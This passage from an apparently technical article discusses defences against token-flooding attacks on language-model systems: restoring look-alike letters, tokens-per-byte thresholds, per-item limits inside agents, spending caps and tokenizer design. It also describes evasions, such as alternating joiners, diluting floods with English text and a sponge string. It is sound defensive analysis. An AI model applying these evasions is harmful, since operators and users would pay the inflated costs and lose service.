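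A simpler filter could delete any joiner that repeats the one before it, since Freytag and colleagues consider such repeats almost always misplaced. An attacker could evade this filter by alternating joiners and non-joiners. Legitimate text occasionally alternates them too, but only two or three at a time, so a cap on their number per visible character would catch the long sequences.

### Rewriting look-alike letters

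A program can restore ordinary letters if it has a table of look-alikes. paultendo wrote a library for this, namespace-guard, and tested it on the altered documents from the "Denial of Spend" study. Its table contained 2,218 pairs, 1,425 from Unicode's list and 793 that paultendo had found by comparing characters in 230 fonts. The library restored every altered term in all 12 kinds of altered document, and the cost of the flooded contract fell from 5.2 times the original to 1.0 times. Processing 10,000 characters took less than a millisecond.

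This was an easy test, because the letters in the attack and the table in the defence came from the same research. An attacker who finds a new look-alike can still get past the library. The tables are also still changing. Socket's *namespace-guard* page describes a March 2026 version with 4,174 measured pairs, and the Unicode Consortium (2026) announced in May that version 18.0 would significantly revise its own list.

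By default, the library changes a look-alike only in a word that already contains Latin letters. In "all" mode, it changes every look-alike.

| Input | Default mode | "All" mode |
|---|---|---|
| "assumes" with one Cyrillic letter | restored | restored |
| "waives" with every letter replaced | unchanged | restored |
| Москва (Moscow, in Russian) | unchanged | о, с and а become Latin letters |

"All" mode could make ordinary Russian text take up more tokens by replacing Cyrillic letters with Latin lookalikes. Москва would look the same on screen, but the Latin letters would block the merges that the tokenizer learned from Russian text. The replacements can also change a word's meaning. In Socket's example, the library corrects the Cyrillic letters поп to "non", but поп is also a Russian word for a priest. paultendo recommends the default mode for multilingual text, but that mode still lets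 an attacker replace every letter of a word.

The default mode can still damage text in languages that use the Latin alphabet. The attack used look-alikes such as İ for i, ŧ for t and ƙ for k, and the library could restore the flooded contract only by changing such letters back. But İ is an ordinary capital letter in Turkish, so the library would probably change İstanbul to istanbul. Northern Sámi uses ŧ, and Hausa treats ƙ and k as different letters.

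In the earlier post on Unicode's list, paultendo argued against using it to rewrite text, because it records what a character looks like, which may differ from what it means. The old long s in "teſt" looks like an f, so the word becomes "teft". The user name "account10", written with a mathematical 1, becomes "accountlo". For user names, paultendo advised rejecting suspicious characters. A company that receives an altered contract could likewise ask the sender for a clean copy. If it rewrites the contract instead, it should keep the original as evidence of tampering.

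paultendo also suggests asking the model whether a document contains manipulated characters, which worked in every test. This helps detect tampering but does not save money, because the model has to read the expanded text to answer. For the flooded contract, a separate question would add roughly another 4,500 input tokens.

### Tokens per byte

A program can also flag any text whose number of tokens per byte exceeds a threshold. This works without identifying the characters responsible.

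paultendo proposes such a check and gives the example of a document with five times as many tokens as its byte length suggests. That threshold is too high, because hostile text can reach only about four times the ratio of English, or nearly five times with a tokenizer that compresses English very well. Look-alike letters also take more bytes than the originals, which hides part of the increase.

A lower threshold can be tested on three texts, assuming four bytes per token for English:

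1. An English text of 4,000 bytes becomes about 1,000 tokens, or 0.25 per byte.
2. A Hindi translation has about 2.5 times as many bytes, or 10,000. With o200k_base, where Hindi has a premium of 1.61, it becomes 1,610 tokens, or 0.16 per byte. With Qwen3's premium of 4.56, it becomes 4,560 tokens, or 0.46 per byte.
3. The clean contract took 881 tokens, which suggests about 3,500 bytes. If the flood enlarged it as much as the sample clause, from 43 bytes to 77, the result has about 6,300 bytes. Its 4,567 tokens are then about 0.72 per byte.

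A threshold of 0.5 flags the flooded contract and accepts both English and Hindi, though Hindi only narrowly on Qwen3. Other languages do worse, and the next table shows which of the seven languages Zhang and colleagues measured would cause false alarms in ordinary text.

| Threshold | Qwen3.8 | MiniMax-M3.1-Flash | MiniCPM5-2B | Flags the flooded contract? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Khmer, Armenian, Amharic | Thai, Khmer, Sinhala, Armenian, Amharic | Khmer, Sinhala, Armenian, Amharic | yes |
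| 0.5 | Amharic | Khmer, Sinhala, Armenian, Amharic | Khmer, Sinhala, Armenian, Amharic | yes |
| 0.9 | none | none | Khmer, Sinhala, Armenian | no |

On Qwen3.8, a file of only digits would also exceed every threshold, because each digit takes one token.

These false alarms are easy to overlook during development. tianpan.co (2026) describes multilingual systems that work well in English tests and then exceed their budget fourfold in the first week of real use. An alarm based on the English budget would flag customers who write in other languages as attackers.

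Comparing each text with the normal token-to-byte ratio for its language would reduce the problem. Russian averages 0.15 tokens per byte on Qwen3.8, so a Russian text at 0.5 would be suspicious, while an Amharic text at 0.5 would not. This requires a program that can identify the language even after an attacker has altered the characters, and a separate set of normal ratios for every tokenizer.

An attacker can lower the average number of tokens per byte by adding ordinary text. An email with 25,000 four-byte selectors may have 100,000 tokens in 100,000 bytes, or 1 token per byte. If the attacker adds 200,000 bytes of English, the email has 150,000 tokens in 300,000 bytes, or 0.5 per byte. The program can prevent this dilution by checking the text in short pieces of, say, 1,000 bytes, but this produces more false alarms from tables of numbers or lists of foreign names.

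Because of these errors, the ratio is better for flagging documents for inspection than for rejecting them. A program could use it to choose which texts to strip of look-alikes and selectors, leaving most customers' documents unchanged.

### Limits inside an agent

An agent needs its own limits because text can reach it through many tools. The program should apply them to each email or web page separately, so that one oversized item doesn't push out the others in the same result.

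Each result can go through the same two checks as other input. A byte limit comes first, to avoid tokenizing enormous results, followed by an exact token limit. The token limit leaves less room for text in Amharic or Khmer.

Keeping a large result in a file outside the conversation preserves the text without sending it to the model at every step. The agent sees a short extract and can request more, but each further extract needs a limit in bytes or tokens, not lines. The disadvantage for users is that the agent may miss something important in a part it never opens.

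If the provider rejects a request because the history is too long, the program can replace the newest tool result with a short note and try again. The note should give the result's source and size so that the model can tell the user what is missing. The program also has to save a record of which message it removed, or a new session could load the same email and fail again. A customer who sends an unusually long but legitimate email may then have to wait until a person reads it.

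A spending cap for each task limits the damage from text that passes all these checks. In the earlier example, 50,000 extra tokens cost $0.40 per request on Claude Fable 5.2 without caching. Ignoring the cost of the normal work, a $2 cap would stop the task after five requests. With caching, the extra tokens cost $0.59 across all 20 requests, so the task would never reach the cap.

An attacker could also use a spending cap to interrupt an agent, because the extra tokens use up the task's budget. Legitimate users with long tasks would hit the same cap. Pausing the task to ask for approval is less disruptive than cancelling it, at least when someone is available to answer. Operators of unattended agents can instead reserve capacity for important work, as the five cyber security agencies recommend.

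### Would a different tokenizer solve the problem?

Larger vocabularies help many legitimate users, as the falling premium for Hindi shows, but an input can still take up to one token per byte. Developers could give each of the 256 selectors its own token, which would use 0.13% of o200k_base's vocabulary. An emoji with 250,000 selectors would then take 250,000 tokens instead of up to a million. Halving that would require a token for each of the 65,536 possible pairs of selectors, equal to about a third of the vocabulary.

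An attacker could then switch to other text. The string "A/h/z/g/r/p/p/i/", from the work on sponge examples, uses only keyboard characters that already have their own tokens, and it still takes one token per byte. Preventing this would require a vocabulary with long tokens for every possible sequence of characters.

Rare tokens can also cause problems, probably because the model sees too few examples of them in training. Willison describes " davidjl", which appears to come from a Reddit user name and had its own token in GPT-4's vocabulary. When users asked the model to repeat it, it wrote "jndl" or "JDL".

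Better compression of ordinary text also widens the gap between its token count and that of hostile text of the same size. *SuperBPE* (2025) describes a tokenizer whose tokens can span several words, so it needs fewer tokens than ordinary BPE for the same text. The advantage grows with the size of the vocabulary. If English averaged six bytes per token instead of four, text that the tokenizer could not compress would take six times as many tokens as English of the same size, up from four times. The attack would use no more tokens, but a limit based on English would underestimate its token count by more.

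A model that read bytes directly would use one unit per byte for both English and hostile text, so the byte limit would measure exactly how much the model reads. It would also narrow the widest gaps between languages. A Khmer text would take about three times as many units as its English translation, in line with its size in bytes, instead of 14 times as many with Mistral's Tekken tokenizer. But English would take about four times as many units as it does now, and an emoji with 250,000 selectors would still take up a million units.

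Some newer designs avoid the computation needed to read every byte separately. The *Byte Latent Transformer* (Pagnoni et al., 2024) groups bytes into longer units called patches, starting a new patch where the next byte is hard to predict. A long run of identical selectors would therefore probably produce few patches. Random selectors could produce many more than English of the same size, so the attack could still work with patches in place of tokens. Counting the patches exactly would require running the small model that predicts the bytes, but each patch contains at least one byte, so a byte limit would still cap the total.
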